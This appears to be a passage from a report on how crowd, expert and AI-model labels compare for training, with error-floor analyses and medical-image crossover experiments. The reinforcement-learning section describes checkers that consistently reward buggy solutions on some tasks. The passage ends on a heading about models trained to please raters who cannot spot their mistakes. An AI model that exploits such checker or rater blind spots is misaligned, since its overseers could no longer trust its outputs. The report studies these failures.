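The second crowd is wrong 20% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 70% of the time on the remaining tenth, perhaps because those items have a wrong answer that sounds right. Its average error rate is still 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the right answer.

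| Votes per item | Even errors | Uneven errors: easier items | Uneven errors: harder items | Uneven errors: all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% | 22% | 83% |
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 16% | 86% |
| 11 | 97% | 99% | 8% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With one vote per item, the two crowds are equally accurate. With more votes, the uneven crowd's accuracy approaches 90% but can't exceed it, because its majority is wrong on the harder 10% of items. A model trained on single votes can't get below 10% error either, since it learns whichever answer is more common among similar items.

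The usual checks would mislead the lab. Two members of the uneven crowd agree on 67% of items, compared with 62.5% for the even crowd, so the worse crowd looks more consistent. Testing the finished model against more labels from the same crowd doesn't help either. A perfect model would disagree with the uneven crowd's labels 25% of the time, while a model that had learned the crowd's mistakes would disagree only 21% of the time, so it would look better.

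The 90% limit assumes that the model can tell the items raters usually get right from the rest. If it has to apply one rule to both kinds, the correct rule may still fit the labels best, because the items raters usually get right make up nine tenths of the total. Larger models can draw finer distinctions, so they are more likely to be able to learn the raters' mistake.

Labels that are wrong 70% of the time also contain as much information as labels that are wrong 30% of the time, since a lab could reverse them. But the lab would need to know which items to reverse, and it can't learn that from the cheap labels. Labels that don't depend on the truth at all are worse. In a proof in *Label Noise* (2024), raters give an item the same stock answer whatever the true answer is. Seeing the item again then reveals nothing about the true answer, and if there are K equally likely answers, any method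 will be wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

### Errors that favor one answer

Some questions have no single right answer. If 60% of well-informed people would prefer response A to response B, a model's best prediction is A. Suppose cheap raters would agree with the well-informed, except that 30% of those who should choose A choose B instead, perhaps because B is longer, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The share of labels favoring A is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%, so the model learns to predict B, even though no rater is wrong more than 30% of the time.

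Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study errors of this general kind, whose probability depends on both the item and its true label. They let ρ be an upper limit, over all items, on the sum of two probabilities: that a rater turns a true "yes" into "no", and that a rater turns a true "no" into "yes". Counting each mistake as 1, they prove that training on the noisy labels costs at most

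3ρ + 4G(n)

in extra error, with high probability. G(n) shrinks to zero as the number of labels n grows, but 3ρ does not. The bound is too loose to predict the floor in a real project, since at ρ = 0.3 it allows an extra error of 90%. However, they also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a floor proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that a lab facing such errors needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

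### The same threshold in reinforcement learning

A similar threshold appears when an automatic checker rewards a model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a checker that accepts a fraction TPR of correct answers and a fraction FPR of wrong ones. In its model, the outcome depends on the sign of

J = TPR − FPR

Training raises accuracy to 100% if J is positive, lowers it to zero if J is negative, and lets it drift without improving if J is zero. A smaller positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. If a checker misjudges correct and wrong answers at the same rate η, then J = 1 − 2η, so J is positive only when the error rate is below one half.

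*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with real checkers that sometimes accept buggy solutions but still distinguish right from wrong on average. Wrong solutions did not multiply, as the theory predicts, but in two of the three families studied their share stayed flat instead of shrinking. Close to half of the mistaken reward in a run went to genuine bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict. A checker that distinguishes right from wrong on average can therefore still consistently reward the wrong behavior on a few tasks.

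### Deriving the crossover

A lab that already has some expert labels can avoid the cheap raters' error floor by leaving their labels out. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, propose a formula for deciding when it should. If n_e is the number of expert labels and n_w the number of cheap ones, the trained model's error is

R = α / (n_e + λn_w)^β + δ / (1 + γn_e)^ρ + r

The term with α is the error from having too few labels. Both kinds of label reduce it, and λ converts a number of one kind into the equivalent number of the other. α sets the size of this error when labels are scarce, and β sets how quickly it falls as the number of labels grows.

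The term with δ is the bias the model picks up from the cheap rater, and δ is the size of that bias when there are many cheap labels and no expert labels. Adding expert labels reduces the bias at a rate set by γ and ρ (a different ρ from Im and Grigas's), but adding cheap labels does not. The last term, r, is the error that would remain even with unlimited expert labels, for example because some images don't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

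To find the crossover, compare two ways of training:

- With expert labels only, there is no cheap rater's bias to learn, so the error is α / n_e^β + r.
- With a very large number of cheap labels and relatively few expert ones, the α term almost vanishes and the bias is almost untouched, so the error is about δ + r.

The two are equal when α / n_e^β = δ, which gives

n* = (α / δ)^(1/β)

Adding cheap labels improves the model when there are fewer than n* expert labels and makes it worse when there are more. If α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the crossover n* is (1 / 0.1)² = 100 expert labels. Halving the bias δ to 0.05 raises it to 400. The formula does not include the price of a cheap label, so even free ones make the model worse beyond the crossover.

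The derivation assumes that the expert labels barely correct the bias. If they correct it quickly, cheap labels remain useful for longer.

### Three tests on medical images

Xu, James and Ryu tested the formula on three public sets of medical images. The cheap labels came from BiomedCLIP, an AI model trained on 15 million biomedical figures and their captions. The expert labels were the datasets' own diagnoses. They trained small image classifiers on various mixtures of the two and scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

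| Images | Cheap labels added | Expert labels | AUC, expert labels only | AUC, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 50,000 | 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| | | 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| | | 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| Skin lesions | 5,000 | 20 | 0.568 | 0.602 |
| | | 50 | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| | | 500 | 0.812 | 0.672 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 | 50 | 0.532 | 0.622 |
| | | 500 | 0.641 | 0.626 |
| | | 5,000 | 0.746 | 0.671 |

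The crossover came at about 100 expert labels for lymph-node tissue, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Below these points, cheap labels helped a lot. With only ten expert labels, the tissue classifier was little better than guessing, but adding cheap labels raised its AUC to 0.846.

Beyond the crossover, the losses were also large. Adding 50,000 cheap labels to 5,000 expert labels lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.874, about the same as 100 expert labels gave on their own. Adding only 1,000 cheap labels lowered it to 0.954. The large loss was partly due to the training method, which gave every label equal weight even though the expert labels were only one eleventh of the total. A lab could instead train on the cheap labels first and the expert labels second.

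Using a larger classifier didn't raise the ceiling. The researchers tried six classifiers with 8 million to 89 million parameters on the tissue images. With 50 expert labels or fewer, their best AUCs all fell between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. Two training methods designed for noisy labels didn't move the crossover on skin lesions either, although they reduced the losses beyond it. With 1,000 expert labels, the better method raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.755, but leaving out the cheap labels gave 0.854.

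Another option is to keep only the cheap labels for which BiomedCLIP's confidence was high. On the tissue images, this raised the labels' accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6% but discarded about half of them. With 20 or fewer expert labels, having fewer cheap labels made results slightly worse, but with 50 or more, the higher accuracy improved AUC by 0.01 to 0.03.

The formula describes these results but may not explain them. Including the bias term improved the fit in every case, from 0.66 to 0.86 on X-rays, for instance, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits better. Another reason for doubt is that the fitted exchange rates on skin lesions were 1.46 and 3.84, which would make an AI model's label worth more than an expert's. The measured crossovers are better evidence than these fitted values.

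### Random errors at the same rate

To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, the researchers also randomly flipped some of the correct labels to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. On tissue images, where that rate was 27.2%, classifiers trained on 50,000 randomly corrupted labels reached AUCs between 0.938 and 0.958. With BiomedCLIP's labels, AUCs stayed between 0.841 and 0.854. On skin lesions, classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.075 to 0.195 lower than those trained on randomly corrupted labels.

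Even the random errors reduce the labels' value more than the classical rule predicts. By that rule, 50,000 labels with an error rate of 27.2% should be worth about 10,400 correct ones. Training on them with only ten expert labels added gave an AUC of 0.946, between the results for 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels. Ordinary training evidently doesn't extract all the information in noisy labels.

The result reversed on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's labels beat labels with random errors by 0.027 to 0.044. Each X-ray has 15 separate yes-or-no labels, and most of the findings are rare. Suppose a disease is present in 200 of 10,000 X-rays. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves 143 true positives and about 2,770 false ones. These errors would average out with enough X-rays, but 5,000 is far too few. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers copied that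 judgment to all 15 labels. These crude labels still contained useful information because most of the diseases are more likely to appear in abnormal X-rays.

The same shortcut hurt performance on the label "no finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. BiomedCLIP's score was high for abnormal images, so copying it to this label trained the classifier to give ill patients higher "no finding" scores than healthy ones. The resulting AUC was 0.284, much worse than guessing. With 50 expert labels, adding cheap ones raised the average AUC over all 15 labels by 0.091 but lowered the AUC for "no finding" at every quantity tested.

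Crossovers for individual labels ranged from 50 expert labels for "no finding" to more than 5,000 for pneumonia, where cheap labels were still helping at the largest budget tested. They tended to come later for diseases that BiomedCLIP's labels captured well, but not always. Fluid around the lungs had one of the highest ceilings (0.751) but a crossover of 500, while an enlarged heart had a lower ceiling (0.586) and a later crossover (1,000). A lab that tracks only the average may therefore add cheap labels where they do harm, or drop them where they would still help.

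### Deciding whether to add cheap labels

The researchers turned their results into a rule that requires no curve fitting:

- Train one model on the expert labels alone and another mostly on cheap labels.
- Score both on the same held-out set of expert labels.
- Add the cheap labels only if the model trained mostly on them scores higher. Otherwise, spend the next dollar on experts.

In tests on 42 combinations of dataset, classifier, labeler and number of labels, the rule correctly predicted whether cheap labels would help in 39, including all 30 where the effect was statistically significant. In the other three, the rule predicted that cheap labels would not help, but they helped slightly, by 0.017 at most.

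This record is less impressive than it looks, because the 42 combinations cover only skin lesions and X-rays, and many lie far beyond the crossover, where the answer is obvious. In each group, one of the mixed models also serves as the ceiling, so for that combination the prediction and the outcome are the same comparison. The rule was least stable with 10 or 20 expert labels on skin lesions, when the lab would need it most. Repeating the experiment with a different random sample could then reverse the advice.

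The crossover also depends on how well a lab trains its model, not just on the quality of the labels. In a separate experiment on skin lesions, the same labeler with the same instructions raised the AUC by 0.053 at 100 expert labels, whereas it lowered the AUC by 0.051 in the main experiment. The expert-only classifier scored only 0.531 in the separate experiment, compared with 0.656 in the main one. A lab should therefore measure its own crossover instead of relying on a published one.

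If crossovers for legal feedback came as early as these, a lab would reach them well within a $100,000 budget. At $70.50 per lawyer's review, 100 reviews cost $7,050 and 500 cost $35,250. But judging chatbot answers is very different from classifying images, so the crossover could come much earlier or later.

### Labels that leave information out

A cheap label can also be limited because it measures something broader than the lab wants to predict. Suppose a lab wants to predict how a response would score on factuality, relevance, safety, clarity and style. It can pay for all five scores, or pay less for one overall score. Even a perfectly accurate overall score can't show whether a mediocre response was unsafe or badly written.

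Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, work out when the overall score is worth buying. In their model, it is a weighted average of K separate scores plus some random noise, and the goal is to predict all K. They first assume that the lab knows the weights. The value of the overall score then depends on

v = (c_d / c_o) × (σ_d² / σ_o²) × (w₁² + … + w_K²)

where c_d and c_o are the prices of a detailed label and an overall score, σ_d² and σ_o² are the variances of their noise, and w₁ to w_K are the weights. v measures how much a dollar spent on overall scores reveals about the weighted average, compared with a dollar spent on detailed labels.

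Suppose the lab spends a share s of its budget on overall scores. Compared with an error of K when it buys only detailed labels, its error is

(K − 1) / (1 − s) + 1 / (1 + (v − 1)s)

An overall score measures only one combination of the K criteria. The other K − 1 independent combinations depend entirely on detailed labels, so the error in each grows as the lab buys fewer of them. For a very small s, these errors grow by (K − 1)s in total, while the error in the combination that the overall score measures falls by (v − 1)s. The overall score is therefore worth buying only if

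v > K

This condition is hard to meet. If the five criteria have equal weight, the squared weights add up to 1/5, so with equally noisy labels a detailed label must cost more than 25 times as much as an overall score. If it costs only five times as much, which would be natural for five times as many judgments, the lab should buy only detailed labels.

The benefit is small even when the condition holds. With five equally weighted criteria, overall scores reduce error by 2% if detailed labels cost 50 times as much, and by 10% if they cost 250 times as much. In both cases the best plan spends only about 5% of the budget on overall scores. Even free, perfectly accurate overall scores would remove all the error in one of the K combinations and none in the others, so the gain is always below 1/K, or 20% for five criteria.

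If the lab doesn't know how raters weigh the criteria, it has to learn the weights from the same labels. The threshold then rises from K to

dK / (d − K + 1)

where d is the number of features that the model uses to describe each item. For five criteria and 20 features, v must exceed 6.25 instead of 5, and the largest possible gain falls from 20% to 16%. With only six features, v must exceed 15, and the gain can't reach 7%.

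Xu, Jha and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data that matched their assumptions, including linear relationships and fixed weights. In one simulation with v at 20 times the threshold, a method that learned the weights as it went reduced cumulative error by 5.3%. At five times the threshold, the improvement was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Real raters may weigh safety heavily in one response and ignore it in the next, which would make an overall score harder to interpret. The limits also apply only if the lab needs to measure every criterion. If it cares only about overall quality, the overall score measures that directly.

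## How do experts, crowd workers and AI raters compare on the same tasks?

On simple judgments about text and images, the pooled votes of a few non-experts often match one expert. Crowds do worse than experts when a task has complicated rules or requires knowledge they lack. In recent comparisons on several text tasks, AI models have given better labels than crowd workers at a small fraction of the price, though different models can make the same mistakes.

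*Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that crowds can match experts when the answer is explicit in the text. For example, a reader without medical training may be able to find the cause of a disease in a medical report by looking for the words "because of". Experts have a greater advantage when the answer requires interpretation.

### Everyday language

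The best-known early evidence for crowd workers comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to collect ten crowd labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already labeled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. The researchers averaged the ratings of several workers and compared the result with experts' ratings. Across the emotions, it took an average of four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, the average of ten workers had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' ratings, still slightly below a single expert's 0.71.

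Crowds also did well on tasks with clearer answers. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, ten workers voting together gave the expert answer 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such questions. When workers voted on which of two events in a news story happened first, the result was right 94% of the time.

Snow and colleagues then trained simple programs to predict the emotion ratings. A program trained on one crowd rating per headline did better on five of seven scales than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest that an expert's personal habits affect every label in a set, whereas crowd labels come from several people whose habits partly cancel out. This is weak evidence because all of the programs predicted emotions poorly. The average correlation with expert ratings was 0.14 for the crowd-trained program and 0.12 for the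 expert-trained one.

A more recent experiment shows how the gap grows with the complexity of the task. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had an expert, students, crowd workers and an AI model label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The expert was one PhD student experienced in this kind of labeling. Each sentence also got three labels from crowd workers, three from students and five from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from March 2025, and they used the majority label from each of these groups.

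In the simpler task, raters chose the topics of a sentence, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion of each was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. The researchers trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences labeled by two experts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of these models. Both missed and false labels lower the score.

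| Task | Model trained on the labels | Crowd | Students | Gemma 3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and opinion | BERT classifier | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Topic, opinion and exact words | T5 (MvP method) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task, the source of the labels changed the results by less than two points. On the harder task, expert labels beat crowd labels by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. Crowd workers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several pieces.

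These workers knew as much about restaurants as the expert did, but they lacked practice with the labeling rules. The expert had helped create the original dataset and only had to check its existing labels, keeping 1,333 unchanged, revising 92 and removing 10. Part of the expert's advantage in this experiment was therefore familiarity with the rules, which a lab might be able to teach to cheaper raters.

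### Medical images and wildlife photographs

Several medical studies have found that a pooled crowd can match a specialist, but their crowds were unusual. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked users of a phone app whether lung ultrasound clips showed no B-lines, separate ones or merged ones. B-lines are bright streaks that indicate congestion in the lungs. The reference answer was the majority opinion of six experts. On 198 test clips, the crowd matched it 87.9% of the time and the average expert 85.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

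The app trained its users by showing them the accepted answer after many of the clips, and it paid prizes to the best performers. The researchers counted an opinion only if the user had been right on at least 80% of recent clips with known answers. This left 114 of the 426 users and about a third of the opinions. Of those remaining users, 53% had medical experience. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the app.

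The average hides a weakness in the crowd's performance on one kind of clip.

| Experts' majority answer | Test clips | Average expert matched it | Crowd matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The crowd did best on clips without B-lines, which made up 70% of the test. If the three categories had counted equally, the average expert would have scored 78.2% and the crowd 76.1%. More votes would not have helped much with separate B-lines, because accuracy had nearly stopped improving after seven votes and each test clip already had about 41 counted votes on average.

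Using the crowd also saved little or no money compared with using one expert. The experts judged 3.9 clips a minute, so one expert could have labeled all 2,384 clips in about ten hours. That would cost about $1,800 at $180 an hour, the high platform median for medicine. The app's prizes came to $1,100, and the six experts spent about five hours in total labeling the 195 clips used to train the crowd. At the same rate, those hours add $900, which brings the crowd's total to about $2,000. For a task that takes an expert 15 seconds, the main reason to use a crowd is that it pools many opinions.

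The word "non-expert" can also mislead. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) asked people to assign magnified photographs of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses. A single non-expert was right 58.6% of the time, a single expert 68.4%, and eight non-experts voting together 68.5%. But the study counted people as experts only if they had more than ten years' experience of examining skin in this way. About 44% of those who registered were board-certified dermatologists, and another 26% were training to become dermatologists. Most of these "non-experts" would therefore not count as a source of cheap labels under the definition used here.

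Their errors were far from independent. If each had been right 58.6% of the time on every image, with errors spread evenly over the other six diagnoses, eight votes would have given the right answer about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 68.5%, which suggests that many doctors made the same mistake on some lesions. Compared with a single expert, the pooled non-experts correctly identified more of the malignant lesions (77% against 74%) but fewer of the harmless ones (80% against 86%).

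Other image studies have had mixed results:

- In photographs of birds taken from the air, the crowd's combined count was 91% of the experts' count, according to *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*. When the two groups marked a bird in the same place, they agreed on its type 99.4% of the time, so finding the birds was harder than identifying them.
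- On photographs of the retina, Mechanical Turk workers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 71% against expert grades, as *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* reports. If a tenth of patients had the disease, about three quarters of the images flagged at those rates would be false alarms.
- *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research*, a review, describes one project in which volunteers were about as accurate as pathologists at identifying cancer cells, and another in which a crowd could not outperform medical professionals at finding breast cancer in biopsy images.

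Outlining a region in an image takes more skill than choosing a category. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* compares adding medical and non-medical annotators to a project. When the project had one medical annotator, adding three people without medical training, who drew simplified outlines, improved one trained model's accuracy by 5.8%, while adding a second medical annotator improved it by 9.2%. When the project already had two medical annotators, adding two non-medical ones improved accuracy by 1.8%, while adding a third medical one improved it by 6.9%.

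### Questions that require specialist knowledge

GPQA, published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, measures the gap between experts and other skilled people on multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having full web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

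If errors are random and spread evenly over the wrong options, an expert's answer carries about 26% as much information as a correct label by the measure introduced earlier, and a non-expert's carries about 1.5%. One expert answer would therefore be worth about 18 non-expert ones. The true number is probably higher, because non-experts are likely to fall for the same plausible wrong options.

AI models have since passed both groups. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. On exam questions like these, AI models are now both the cheapest raters and more accurate than a typical specialist. But labeling is a somewhat different skill, because the rater has to apply someone else's guidelines to material that often has no single correct answer.

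Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested that skill on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had labeled and reached a consensus on. Given the same guidelines as the experts, four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, matched the experts' labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. Their accuracy varied greatly by task, even within one profession. They scored 84% to 87% on a legal dataset about contracts and 43% to 47% on another legal dataset.

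Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average score of all four. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were only slightly better. All six models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a lab could expect today. The variation between tasks is more likely to persist, so a lab should test a model on the intended task even if the model did well on a related one.

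### Judging chatbot answers

People's ratings of chatbot answers depend partly on features that anyone can see. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates ratings to the properties of the answers, after accounting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the order of the answers. Length had the strongest association with ratings. The table shows how large a difference in rating points was associated with each feature.

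| Feature of the answer | Associated change in rating |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | −2.1 |

(The figure for length is for an increase of one standard deviation.)

Longer answers may contain more useful information, and relevance also mattered a great deal, so these associations do not prove that people preferred style to correctness. Together, the features, the model and the order of the answers explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation. But raters who can't check the content can still see length and headings, so a shared preference for either could cause systematic errors.

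For HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset from 2025, Nvidia had specialists compare responses about science and programming and responses in languages other than English. Measuring how much the specialists improved the labels would require crowd workers to judge the same responses.

### AI models against crowd workers

The broadest recent comparison of all three kinds of rater comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a yes-or-no question about texts from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a political message attacks an opponent. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 AI models each labeled 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions. The models' release dates ranged from May 2024 (Mistral 7B) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5). 165 crowd workers also each labeled 20 texts from one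 study.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is rare. The PhD students agreed 90% of the time on whether a text discussed commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. Few of the texts discussed such issues, so raters who nearly always answered "no" would also have agreed most of the time.

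On the seven studies where the PhD students agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61. All models except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven studies, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and these models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups of studies. Half of the texts the crowd workers labeled were those on which the models disagreed most, so the workers' absolute scores would probably have been higher on a random sample.

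Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared crowd workers' labels with an AI model's labels as training data. They collected German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts to train a small classifier that detects hostility toward immigrants. Crowd workers labeled 3,800 comments for training, at a cost the researchers put at $316. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, labeled those comments and about 21,000 more for $28. The team trained four types of classifier on each set and scored them against the majority vote of crowd workers on separate comments. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

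| Classifier | 3,800 crowd labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With the same number of labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on the crowd's, or better. With 6.5 times as many labels from GPT-5.2, three of the four classifiers did better than when trained on the crowd's labels. The reference was the crowd's own majority vote, which should favor classifiers trained on that crowd's labels, so these results are stronger evidence for GPT-5.2 than they first appear.

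The cost comparison slightly overstates the price of the crowd's training labels. The researchers divided the total cost of human labeling by the number of comments, but several workers labeled each test comment, while each training comment got only one label. Dividing by the number of individual judgments instead lowers the cost of the crowd's training labels to about $194, which is still seven times the cost of the larger GPT-5.2 set. At GPT-5.2's price, $316 would pay for labels on the entire collection of 278,000 comments, most of which have nothing to do with immigration. With labels this cheap, a lab will probably run out of useful items to label before it spends its budget.

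The wording of the question affected both people and models. In a pilot, crowd workers who answered one broad question about hostility barely agreed with one another. The researchers then split it into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of comments as hostile when given the broad question and 21.8% when given the two questions. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62% to 34%, close to the crowd's rate. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, also answered the two questions, but its labels were only about as valuable overall as the crowd's.

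### High agreement can come from shared mistakes

Agreement is an even less reliable guide to accuracy for AI models than for crowds, because repeated runs of one model mostly repeat a single opinion. In the restaurant experiment, Gemma's five runs agreed almost perfectly, scoring 97 out of 100 on the simpler task and 90 on the harder one. The two experts who labeled the test sentences agreed less, scoring 87 and 72. Yet as Donhauser and colleagues point out, models trained on Gemma's labels did only about as well as those trained on the students' labels.

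Using different models helps, but they may still share errors. On TikTok comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility more often than the crowd did by 49 percentage points, and Qwen3.5 did so by 55. Changing the question or switching off Qwen's reasoning didn't solve the problem. Hakimi and colleagues suspect that the models react to words about borders appearing alongside negative language, whatever the commenter's position. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores, so a lab that looked only at the average, or at agreement between the two models, would have missed the problem.

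Discussion can also raise agreement faster than accuracy. Tseng and colleagues had groups of three models explain their labels to one another and then label again. After two rounds, the models agreed on nearly every item. Accuracy improved too, but by less than it would have if each group had adopted the right answer whenever one member started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when it was wrong and the other models were right, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave up correct labels.

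In the political science study, the models disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the PhD students, and so did the crowd workers. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models agreed with a student on about 89% of texts where the other two students agreed, but on only 66% where the other two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. But the same pattern would appear if some texts were hard and everyone made more mistakes on them, so it doesn't by itself show that a disputed text has no right answer.

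### Experts disagree, and the reference depends on them

A researcher needs correct answers to show that experts are 20 points more accurate than a crowd. Those answers usually come from other experts, who make mistakes and often disagree, as the ophthalmologists who graded eye scans did.

Errors in the reference make the gap between raters look smaller, just as noisy labels narrow the gap between hypotheses. Suppose that experts are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and crowd workers 60%, and that their errors are independent. The table shows how accurate each group would appear if the reference were one other expert's answer, or the majority vote of three or five other experts.

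| Experts behind the reference | Perfect rater | Another expert | Crowd worker | Apparent expert gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |

With a single expert as the reference, even a perfect rater would appear wrong a fifth of the time, and the 20-point gap would shrink to 12 points. Mistakes that the experts share distort the comparison further, because raters who make the same mistakes get credit for them.

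Including an expert's own vote in the reference has the opposite effect. In the ultrasound study, each expert's opinion was one of the six that decided the correct answer. When Duggan and colleagues rescored the same labels by comparing each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average score fell from 85.0% to 80.8%, while the crowd's barely changed, from 87.9% to 87.4%. The crowd's lead grew from 3 points to nearly 7 and became statistically significant.

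Both versions compare a pooled crowd with individual experts, so they mix the effect of expertise with the effect of pooling. To separate the two, a study would need a second panel of experts who vote as a group, or a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the image. Rinner and colleagues had such a reference for cancers, since laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every malignant case. But too few experts saw each image to allow a test of experts as a group.

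A reference standard is weakest when it comes from one person. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied how TED speakers express feelings and judgments. They had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from the talks and used one senior researcher's labels on 440 sentences as the standard. The AI models agreed well with the senior researcher, while the students did not reach high agreement. The models may have applied the theory better than the students, many of whom were also working in a foreign language. But with only one expert, we can't tell how many of the students' "errors" another expert would have accepted.

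Even a small independent check makes a reference easier to trust. Hakimi and colleagues used a crowd's majority vote as their standard, so they asked an expert to label 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more often than the workers agreed with one another. Sometimes the crowd corrects the reference. In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, raters identified the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The crowd's vote differed from the official answer only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president. Nine of ten workers rejected the official answer, which was that the word meant the head of a company.

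Experts may also disagree because the question is too detailed or too vague. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023), 20 specialists were given a list of 31 features and picked the ones they saw in images of skin lesions. They agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the features into broader groups. Even then, the specialists' typical kappa, which like alpha is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30 for dots, compared with 0.77 for blood vessels. When seven other dermatologists later answered a yes-or-no question about each broad group, kappa for dots was higher, at 0.48, though the simpler question may not explain the whole improvement because the experts were different. A trained and filtered crowd scored 0.53 on the same question.

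The political science study offers a cleaner test, because the same people labeled the same texts twice. When the three PhD students first judged whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement (alpha) was only about 0.27. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and advice on mixed cases, it rose to 0.64. Several recent AI models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students, but two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. A lab with similarly low agreement could improve its labels more by spending a few hours on the instructions than by hiring better raters.

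## What happens when a model is trained to please raters who cannot spot its mistakes?

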